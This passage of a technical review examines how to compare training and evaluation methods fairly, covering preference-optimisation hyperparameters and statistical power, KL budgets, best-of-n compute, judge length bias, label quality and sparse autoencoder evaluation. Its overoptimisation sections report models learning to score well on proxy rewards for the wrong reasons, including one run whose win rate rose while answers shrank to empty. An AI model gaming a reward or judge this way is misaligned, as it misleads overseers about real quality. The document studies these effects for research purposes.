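Gorbatovski and colleagues' results match this estimate. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen 2.5 family, which Li used, on mathematics. The best β was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, the highest value they tried. Li's shared setting of 0.1 was the best one in their search for DPO but 200 times lower than the best one for SimPO, at least on that model.

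The margin made matters worse. SimPO's loss is:

−log σ( β × [average log-probability of y_w − average log-probability of y_l] − γ )

The preferred answer clears the margin when the difference in brackets exceeds γ/β. The SimPO paper recommends a ratio of about 0.5, so a typical token in the preferred answer has to be 1.6 times as likely as one in the other answer. Li's settings give a ratio of 5, which raises that requirement to about 150 times.

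At β = 2.5 and γ = 1.25, the loss pushes the two responses in a pair apart with only 3 percent of its initial strength once the difference reaches 2. With Li's settings, the target is so high that 92 percent of the strength remains at that difference. The model therefore keeps changing in response to pairs it has already learned, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the change.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed with a β of 0.1 and three passes through the data, the same values Li used. The researchers switched to a β of 2.5 and one pass. SimPO still scored only 29.6 percent on GSM8K with one model, against 43.4 for DPO, though with another model it nearly matched DPO. Poor settings probably explain much of SimPO's 11.5-point deficit in Li's experiment, but perhaps not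 all of it.

Li argues that using defaults reflects what practitioners do and that tuning 20 variants would take too many runs. Compute is a real obstacle. Li's study took about 235 GPU-hours, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days, or 66 times as much. Still, developers can learn from an experiment with one setting per method only what to expect if they copy that setting, not which loss is better.

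### Could five seeds have detected a modest gain?

Each of the 19 variants tested against DPO could appear better by chance, so Li used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.26 percent. The correction is legitimate, but with five seeds per method it makes real gains very hard to detect.

DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, its average has to be about 6.2 points higher than DPO's to pass the test. The chance of detecting a real improvement is then:

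| True gain over DPO | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 point | under 1% |
| 4 points | about 17% |
| 7.7 points | about 80% |

Li states that the design had 80 percent power to detect a 1-point gain, but the reported spread contradicts this. With that spread, detecting a 2-point gain at 80 percent power would take about 40 seeds per method.

ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO is therefore weak evidence that it is better, and no evidence that the two are equal. Without the correction, the lead's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The lead may come from the imitation term in ORPO's loss, since plain SFT also beat DPO on this task, by 54.4 percent to 49.1 percent in Li's comparison of model sizes.

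Li also found that runs with different seeds had been identical, because a fault in the training code kept the seed from reaching the part that shuffles the data. Li fixed the fault and repeated the main runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the experiment with 20 variants, however, 12 variants each had exactly the same final loss for all five seeds, so it is unclear what the spread in their accuracy measures.

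### Did SimPO really go from worst to best?

The reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters depends on the scoring method. Strict scoring accepts a number only in the required format, while flexible scoring accepts a number anywhere in the output. The table gives both scores, using the runs from before the repair at 1.5 billion parameters. KTO is a variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

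| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring at 7 billion parameters, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth of five. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal. SimPO's lead under strict scoring may matter to a developer whose software needs answers in a fixed format, but it is not good evidence of better mathematical reasoning.

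That lead is also small and poorly replicated. SimPO beat DPO by 2 points, but the limited number of questions gives each score a standard error of about 1 point. The repeated runs at 7 billion parameters gave identical scores, so they don't show how much scores vary between seeds. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on their Qwen model of the same size, DPO scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K and SimPO scored 78.9 percent.

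## What else must be held equal when comparing methods of learning from preferences?

Even when researchers tune two preference methods equally carefully, differences in four other budgets can determine which one wins. One method may move the model further from its starting point, use more compute on every request, produce longer answers, or learn from a better teacher or better labels.

### Distance from the starting model

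Preference methods train on a stand-in for what people want, either a reward model or a fixed set of labelled pairs. At first, a higher score on the stand-in usually means better answers. Later, the model learns to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons, and their real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of human labellers. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and a language model then optimised its answers against the smaller models. The gold model could score those answers at any stage. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

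picking the best of n samples: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the score is 0.8 at a KL of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, and falls back to 0.8 at a KL of 16. A team that stopped one run at a KL of 6.25 and another at 16 would see a large difference in score, even though both runs used the same method.

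DPO and similar methods also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Researchers compare methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, or plot reward against KL for each method. A small KL suggests that the model has kept most of its earlier abilities, so a method that reaches the same reward at a lower KL has probably done less damage to them.

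### The distance of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling involves no training of the language model. The model writes n answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The standard expression for its distance from the starting model is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This expression can be derived by ranking all possible answers by reward from 0 to 1. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

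This expression is an upper bound on the distance, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. However large n is, selection can at most make the good answer certain, which is a KL of log 2, or 0.69. The expression gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

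The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If n = 16 and no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats, so the expression works well for long free-form text. For yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, it can greatly overstate how far best-of-n has moved.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94 percent for n = 16, when the reward model that picks the answer also judges the comparison. The same rule describes the advantage that a method with 16 tuning trials has over an equally good method with one.

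### Online and offline training at equal distance

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison at equal KL, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, as in ordinary DPO. In online training, it keeps writing new answers, which a preference model labels. They used the same loss (IPO, a relative of DPO) for both, so the main difference was where the answers came from. A gold model with 11 billion parameters supplied the original labels and judged the results, while the models being trained had 770 million.

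On all four datasets tested, online training did better at the same KL, and its best result at any KL was also higher. The gap was wide for summarisation and helpfulness, and narrower for chat and harmlessness.

Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain online training's advantage, because the offline runs were tuned more. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and training length for the offline runs and pooled the results. For online training they used one fixed setting, which earlier work had tuned extensively, but only for summarisation. However, the online method used more compute, because it has to generate answers and train an extra preference model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match compute, so their result leaves open which method a team should choose if compute is its main constraint.

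They also tested whether the online method did better only because its training data was better. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them. This helped little, except on the chat dataset, where it closed much of the gap. Training offline on answers from the finished online models improved only slightly on the starting model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests a different explanation, that offline losses restrain the model poorly when they are computed only on answers it did not write.

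### Why equal KL need not mean equal quality

KL counts every change in a model's output, including useless ones. Suppose a model begins 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly!", and training makes it begin every answer that way without changing anything else. The answers are no better, but the KL is log 100, or 4.6 nats, about as much as from picking the best of 270 samples.

Methods also use KL at very different rates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so best-of-n looked much better at a low KL. But when they plotted the gold score against the score from the smaller reward model, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised a model.

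This objection is weaker against Tang and colleagues, who compared two versions of one training method. Their finding about peak results does not depend on KL. A paper comparing methods as different as best-of-n and PPO needs to show both each method's curve against KL and its best result. Matching KL is still useful if the aim is to limit how far the model drifts, but it does not show that the methods optimised equally hard.

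### Compute at use

Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning at equal KL. But best-of-n has to generate n answers for every request, while a model trained with reinforcement learning needs the training compute only once and then generates one answer per request.

The number of requests at which the two cost the same is:

break-even requests = extra training compute ÷ extra compute per request

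Writing a token takes roughly 2 FLOPs per parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 TFLOPs, ignoring the prompt. Scoring that answer with a reward model of the same size takes about another 8. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 256 TFLOPs per request, compared with 8 for a trained model.

Now suppose the alternative is one pass of DPO over 60,000 pairs, or 60 million tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and running the reference model adds 2, for a total of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Dividing by the 248 TFLOPs saved on each request gives a break-even point of about 15,500 requests. That assumes a suitable reward model already exists. If the team has to train one on the same pairs, best-of-16 also requires training compute, and the break-even point drops to about 3,900.

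A service with a million requests a day would pass either figure within half an hour, but a benchmark with only 805 prompts reaches neither. The extra compute for running best-of-16 on that benchmark is only about 5 percent of what the DPO training takes, so the method seems to need little compute in a research paper but could still need far too much to deploy.

The number of samples needed also rises much faster than the distance. Best-of-16 reaches 1.84 nats, and best-of-1,000 reaches 5.9. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

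Developers can avoid sampling many answers to each prompt during use by training a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n picks, as Meta did with Llama 2. The compute for sampling then belongs in the training budget.

### Answer length

The human and model judges who decide win rates both tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes longer outputs as a direct result of optimisation in both RLHF and DPO. A method can therefore gain on win rate by making answers longer without making them better.

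Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect of answer length on a popular benchmark. Compared against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9 percent when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. It fits the judge's choices with a logistic regression, where σ turns a sum into a probability:

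P(new model wins) = σ( model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term )

The model term represents general quality, the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others, and φ measures how strongly length influences the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

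Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the new model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted win rate is 59 percent. Without the length term it is 40 percent, so the model that seemed to be winning is behind once length is controlled for.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3 percent to 41.9–51.6. It also changed the public ranking:

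| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| Samba-CoE v0.2, best of 16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |

Mistral Large went from 5.6 points behind the best-of-16 system to 1.2 points ahead. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that their developers had been benefiting from the judge's preference for longer answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models in common, that improvement has a p-value of 0.07. Voters there may also share some of the judge's bias.

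Length control does not completely remove the effect of length. The corrected score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6 to 33.8 percent, depending on how much detail the prompt asked for. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that another model's corrected score varied between 23 and 29 percent when its length instructions changed. Part of the remaining effect may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something the user needs.

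Judges also differ. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers, one a padded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The last column gives the same score for markdown-formatted answers against plain text.

| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
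|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

There were only 50 padded pairs, and newer models have replaced all five judges, so the exact values matter less than the spread across judges. A new method could win with one judge and lose with another because of length alone. For four of the five judges, formatting mattered about as much as length or more, and a length-controlled win rate does not correct for it. When one answer was longer because the other had been cut off, all five judges usually chose the complete one.

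Developers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model before training. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two ways of doing this. Both made rewards depend less on length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

An easier safeguard is to check how often the longer answer wins. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) checked this in its own comparisons and found that the longer answer won less than half the time, so a simple preference for length could not explain its gain.

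### Unequal teachers

Sharma and colleagues traced most of the apparent benefit of GPT-4's feedback to the weaker GPT-3.5 answers used in the first stage of training. How widely that result applies depends on the details of their comparison.

Every method used the same prompts, from a set of about 46,000. The two-step procedure used 10 percent of them for imitating written answers and the other 90 percent for DPO with GPT-4's preferences, while the alternative used them all for imitation. With GPT-3.5's answers in the first step, feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models. The gain was similar with Claude's feedback, and it also disappeared once Claude wrote the training answers.

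DPO did not win the comparison, even though some experimental choices favoured learning from feedback. GPT-4 both labelled the preferences and scored the final models, using the same prompt, so DPO was trained towards the judgement that would decide the comparison.

The tuning favoured imitation, because Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for it but gave DPO a single learning rate and a β of 0.05. Later tuning studies found that much lower values of β work best for some models. The paper also used the original AlpacaEval win rate, which does not control for length. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5's answers inflated the apparent gain from feedback. It is less certain that feedback adds nothing after training on a good teacher's answers, because better-tuned DPO might have added something.

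They illustrate a possible mechanism with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers worked better than learning from 500,000 labelled pairs of the student's own. The labels were correct, but hardly any pair contained an answer as good as the teacher's, so the feedback could rarely reinforce one.

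The base model has to be the same too. Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on preference data made with each model's answers. Mistral's win rate was 71.1 percent with its own data and 68.5 percent with Llama's, while Llama's was 45.0 percent with its own data and 47.6 percent with Mistral's. Changing the base model changed the win rate about nine times as much as changing whose answers were in the data.

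### How many labels, and how good?

More computation does not make up for a shortage of labels. Gao and colleagues found that four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance.

The number of labels also limits how much KL is worth spending. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed:

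gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support about 5.3 nats and 100,000 support about 7.6. If one method had 10,000 labels and another had 100,000, comparing them at 7 nats would give them equal KL budgets, but the first would be past the point where more distance can help.

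In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), the best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, this explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape is uncertain. A large model again supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted samples instead of training a language model.

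Datasets with the same number of labels can also differ in label quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model's ranking matched the label for only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes. But when they used its scores and other quality ratings to assemble a new dataset, models trained on that dataset did better on key benchmarks than models trained on the best existing one, even though the new dataset was 30 percent smaller.

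### Does choosing the labels carefully help?

Active selection is meant to get more from each label by picking the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random choice in online DPO, using the same number of labels for both. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers to those prompts that the model itself rated furthest apart.

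They ran 27 combinations of task, model and judge, most of them with three seeds. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of these, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. The table shows some of the results, with the change in accuracy on seven standard ability tests in brackets.

| Task, model and judge | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% (+0.1) | 49.0% (+0.1) |
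| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% (+0.5) | 66.4% (+0.7) |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% (+1.2) | 61.5% (+0.3) |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% (−9.6) | 75.9% (+0.1) |

The last row is the best case for active selection. Under random choice, the model lost much of its general ability on some seeds, which active selection avoided. The win rates in that row are very uncertain, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

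Both methods had the same label budget, but active selection used more compute. Each cycle of labelling and training took 9 seconds with random choice and 181 with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. The extra time could be worthwhile if active selection reduced the number of labels needed from expensive human experts. Here, it usually did no better than random choice with the same number of labels, so it didn't make up for the extra time by saving labels. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and another rule might do better.

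Their experiments also show that a win rate can badly mislead when nobody checks how far the model has moved from where it started. In one run that trained Gemma-2B against the Beaver reward model, the win rate rose from 50 percent to more than 70. During the same run, the average length of the model's answers to 16 prompts fell from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and from step 500 every answer was empty.

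## How can two sparse autoencoders be compared fairly?

One sparse autoencoder (SAE) may reconstruct a language model's activations more accurately than another because it has a better design, or because it has more features active at once, a larger dictionary or more training. Even when these budgets are equal, a fair comparison needs a separate test of the features, because reconstruction error, like a win rate, can improve while what researchers care about gets worse.

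### How an SAE copies an activation

An activation is a list of d numbers, written x. An SAE has a dictionary of m features, where m is usually much larger than d, and copies x in three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x and multiplies the result by a matrix, W_enc. This gives every feature a score.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The features that keep a score are active.
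3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's score by that feature's direction, which is itself a list of d numbers. The sum of these products, plus the offset, is the copy x̂.

In symbols, with z for the scores that survive the rule:

z = rule(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to lower this error. In these symbols, L0 is the average number of nonzero scores in z.

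Designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest scores, so a team sets L0 directly. Older SAEs use a rule called ReLU, which keeps every positive score, and add a penalty of λ times the sum of the scores to the loss. L0 then depends on training, so the team has to try several values of λ to get the L0 it wants.

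The penalty also makes the scores too small. Suppose a single feature has to reproduce the number 1, and λ is 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 0.5, so the copy is half as large as it should be. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by choosing which features are active separately from estimating their strength, and applying the penalty only to the choice.

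### Why researchers plot error against L0

Suppose an activation consists of 5 units of one feature, 3 of another and 1 of a third, with the three directions at right angles. An SAE with one active feature can at best copy the largest part, which leaves a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10. With two active features the error is 1, and with three it is 0, even though the dictionary is equally good in all three cases.

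At a high enough L0, an SAE can copy activations without finding any structure in them. A combination of d independent directions can produce any activation with d dimensions, so reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, Gao and colleagues found that once L0 reached about 256, SAEs began to rely on features active on a large share of inputs. The effect was much stronger at 512, where the features also seemed harder to interpret.

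Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of L0 and plot error against L0. A design whose curve is lower everywhere copies activations better at any sparsity. The horizontal gap between two curves is the difference in how many active features the designs need to reach the same error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gated SAEs need about half as many active features as older SAEs for similar accuracy.

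Many of these plots replace squared error with loss recovered. To measure it, researchers put the SAE's copy into the language model in place of the original activation and see how much worse the model predicts text:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the copy − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The loss-recovered score compares an SAE with a baseline that replaces the activation with zeros, which does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores high. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 percent on GPT-4. Yet when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. A one-point gap near the top of this scale can therefore matter a great deal.

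### Eight designs at one L0

OthelloGPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the model's activations shift from one move to the next. They asked whether this works better on SAE features than on the raw activations, and compared eight SAE designs, each with 8,192 features for activations of 512 numbers.

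At default settings, the eight designs had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808. The highest is more than three times the number of dimensions in the activation. If one of these SAEs had detected illegal moves better than another, the cause could have been its design or the difference in L0, which was as large as 56-fold.

Cao and colleagues matched the designs as follows:

1. They trained or collected SAEs of each design in many configurations, 257 in all. For each design, they picked the configuration with the best average on four measures of how well it reproduced the activations and the state of the board.
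2. They averaged the L0 of those eight picks, which gave a target of 219.16.
3. For each design, they then used the configuration whose L0 was closest to the target, whatever its score.

The matched SAEs had L0 values from 183.79 to 260.13, so the highest was 1.42 times the lowest. A Gated SAE detected illegal moves best, ranking a random illegal move above a random legal one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the raw activations.

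The SAEs still differed in two ways. Five came from an earlier study and had been trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones. The detector corrects for overall scale, but the inputs may still have affected what each SAE learned. The SAEs also differed widely in how well their features described the board, with scores from 0.464 to 0.938 out of 1. This second difference is less of a problem because it comes partly from the SAEs' designs, and equalising it would hide some of what the comparison should measure.

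The shared L0 may also suit some designs better than others. The target L0 is 43 percent of the activation vector's length, and in GPT-2 small the problems with dense features began when L0 reached about a third of that length. A comparison at a single L0 doesn't show whether the Gated SAE would still lead at an L0 of, say, 50.

### What it costs to train an SAE

A dense SAE has d × m weights in its encoder and another d × m in its decoder. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use the standard estimate of 6 FLOPs per weight for each training example, which gives:

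FLOPs per token = 6 × 2dm = 12dm

Activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B have length d = 2,304. Training a sparse autoencoder on them with a dictionary of 16,384 features takes 12 × 2,304 × 16,384 FLOPs per token, or about 4.5 × 10⁸. Training on 500 million tokens takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

A dictionary four times as wide takes four times as much compute per token, so at equal compute it gets only a quarter of the tokens. But wider dictionaries need more tokens. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as m^0.6, which is a factor of 2.3 for a fourfold increase in width. If 500 million tokens are just enough for the narrow dictionary, these are the options for the wide one:

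| Dictionary | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features | 500 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 65,536 features, equal compute | 125 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 65,536 features, equal tokens | 500 million | 9.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 65,536 features, trained until the error stops falling | 1.15 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |

At equal compute, the wide dictionary is trained on about a ninth of the tokens it needs. If it performs worse, that may be because it has not finished training.

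These figures exclude the compute needed to run the language model that produces the activations. At 2 FLOPs per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, or roughly half that if the team runs it only up to a middle layer. Even half is several times the compute the narrow SAE takes. Two SAEs with equal training compute can therefore differ widely in total compute if one is trained on four times as many tokens. A team that saves the activations and reuses them for every SAE avoids most of this difference.

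The formula also assumes that the computer multiplies all the zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips most of them, which can reduce the compute up to sixfold when few features are active. For SAEs trained this way, 12dm therefore overstates the compute. Most of the remaining compute is the encoder's forward pass, since every feature needs a score before the rule can discard it.

### How three teams handled compute

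Training a Gated SAE runs the decoder twice, so each step takes up to 1.5 times as much compute as for an older SAE of the same width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compensated by giving the older SAEs 50 percent more features. Gated SAEs still recovered more loss at the same L0 at every site tested, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that Gated SAEs reconstruct activations better, because the larger dictionary should have helped the older SAEs reach a low error.

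Gao and colleagues object to comparing errors between dictionaries of different widths, even at equal compute. A wider dictionary has more features available for each activation, so it can reach a lower error without a better design. When they compared TopK with other rules, they gave every SAE 32,768 features and varied L0. They also tried four learning rates for ReLU SAEs and three for Gated SAEs. At the same L0, TopK had a clearly lower error than ReLU and about the same error as Gated SAEs.

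Mudide and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison. Their Switch SAE divides the dictionary among N smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router sends each activation to one of them. Only that expert computes scores for its features, so compute per token falls to about 12dm/N. On GPT-2 small, they compared Switch SAEs with a TopK SAE of 24,576 features, using 820 million tokens for each.

In the comparison at equal compute, each expert had its own 24,576 features, for a total of up to 196,608. The Switch SAEs had lower errors than the TopK SAE across L0 values from 8 to 128. In the comparison at equal width, 16 to 128 experts shared the 24,576 features. The Switch SAEs did slightly worse than TopK, though they used 16 to 128 times less compute. One likely reason for the worse result is that 5 to 10 percent of their features had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary.

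| Comparison | Held equal | Left unequal | Lower error at the same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated and older SAEs | Training compute | Older SAEs 50% wider | Gated |
| TopK and ReLU | Width | Tuning procedure | TopK |
| Switch and TopK | Compute per token | Switch 2 to 8 times wider | Switch |
| Switch and TopK | Width | Switch uses 16 to 128 times less compute | TopK, slightly |

Gao and colleagues' objection to unequal widths applies less to Switch SAEs than to dense ones. Making a dense dictionary eight times as wide multiplies the number of possible combinations of 32 active features by about 8³². A Switch SAE with eight experts, each as wide as the original dictionary, multiplies it by only eight, because all 32 features must come from the same expert. The Switch SAE's lower error at equal compute is therefore hard to attribute to a wider choice of features.

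The advantage depended on where in the model the activations came from. At equal width, the Switch SAE with eight experts explained 98.7 percent of the variance in GPT-2 small's main activations at layer 8, and TopK explained 98.9 percent. For the output of the attention component in the same layer, the Switch SAE explained 80.3 percent and TopK 84.6 percent.

### When the true dictionary loses

Even when two SAEs have the same L0, width and training compute, the one with the lower error may have worse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show this in *Sparse but Wrong* with artificial activations, which they built from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. Because they knew the true features, they could compare a trained SAE with one that contained exactly those features, both at an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while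 the SAE with the true features had an error of 4.88.

The trained SAE did better by blending features that tend to occur together. Suppose features A and B each have a strength of 1 and point at right angles. They occur together in 80 percent of inputs, and A occurs alone in the other 20 percent. If only one feature may be active, the true dictionary misses either A or B whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.8. Replacing A with a blend that points halfway between A and B reconstructs the joint inputs perfectly and leaves an error of 0.5 when A is alone. The average error falls to 0.1, but the SAE no longer has a feature for A.

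Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, small changes to the true dictionary can always lower the error. Training therefore moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. They confirmed this in a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, where an SAE that started with the true features blended them when its L0 was 1.8. When two features rarely occurred together, each picked up a negative amount of the other.

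Comparing SAEs at an L0 of 5 would therefore have meant rejecting a perfect one. At that L0, every feature the trained SAE learned was wrong to some degree. At the true L0 of 11, it learned the right features. At 18, it blended some of them again, but many remained correct.

Two SAEs with the same final L0 can also differ because their L0 was different earlier in training. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the true features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end.

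Nobody knows the true features of a real language model or how many are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between pairs of directions in the dictionary. Blending makes directions more alike, and in the artificial data the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one with the best performance on probing tasks. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. That conclusion assumes that language models store concepts as separate directions, as the artificial data did by construction.

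Extreme width causes a similar problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could have a feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so its curve of error against L0 would look ideal, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

In two comparisons, the features of SAE designs with lower error were not visibly better or worse. In a small double-blind study, human experts found the features of Gated SAEs about as interpretable as those of older SAEs. Mudide and colleagues, using a language model as the judge, found the features of Switch and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable at equal compute.

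### Do feature tests give the same ranking as error?

Researchers have also built tests that score the features themselves. The most widely used collection is SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025). Some of its tests use a few features to identify a property of a text, such as its language. In another, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active.

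An SAE with low reconstruction error can score poorly on these tests, and one with high error can score well. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that its first few thousand features have to produce a good copy without the rest. It scores well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones left over. It reconstructs very well but scores poorly on SAEBench.

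In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same pattern in artificial data with known features. The data had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. They trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, and Matching Pursuit SAEs had the lowest error. This ranking also held when they changed how often features occurred, how strongly features were correlated and how much feature strength varied.

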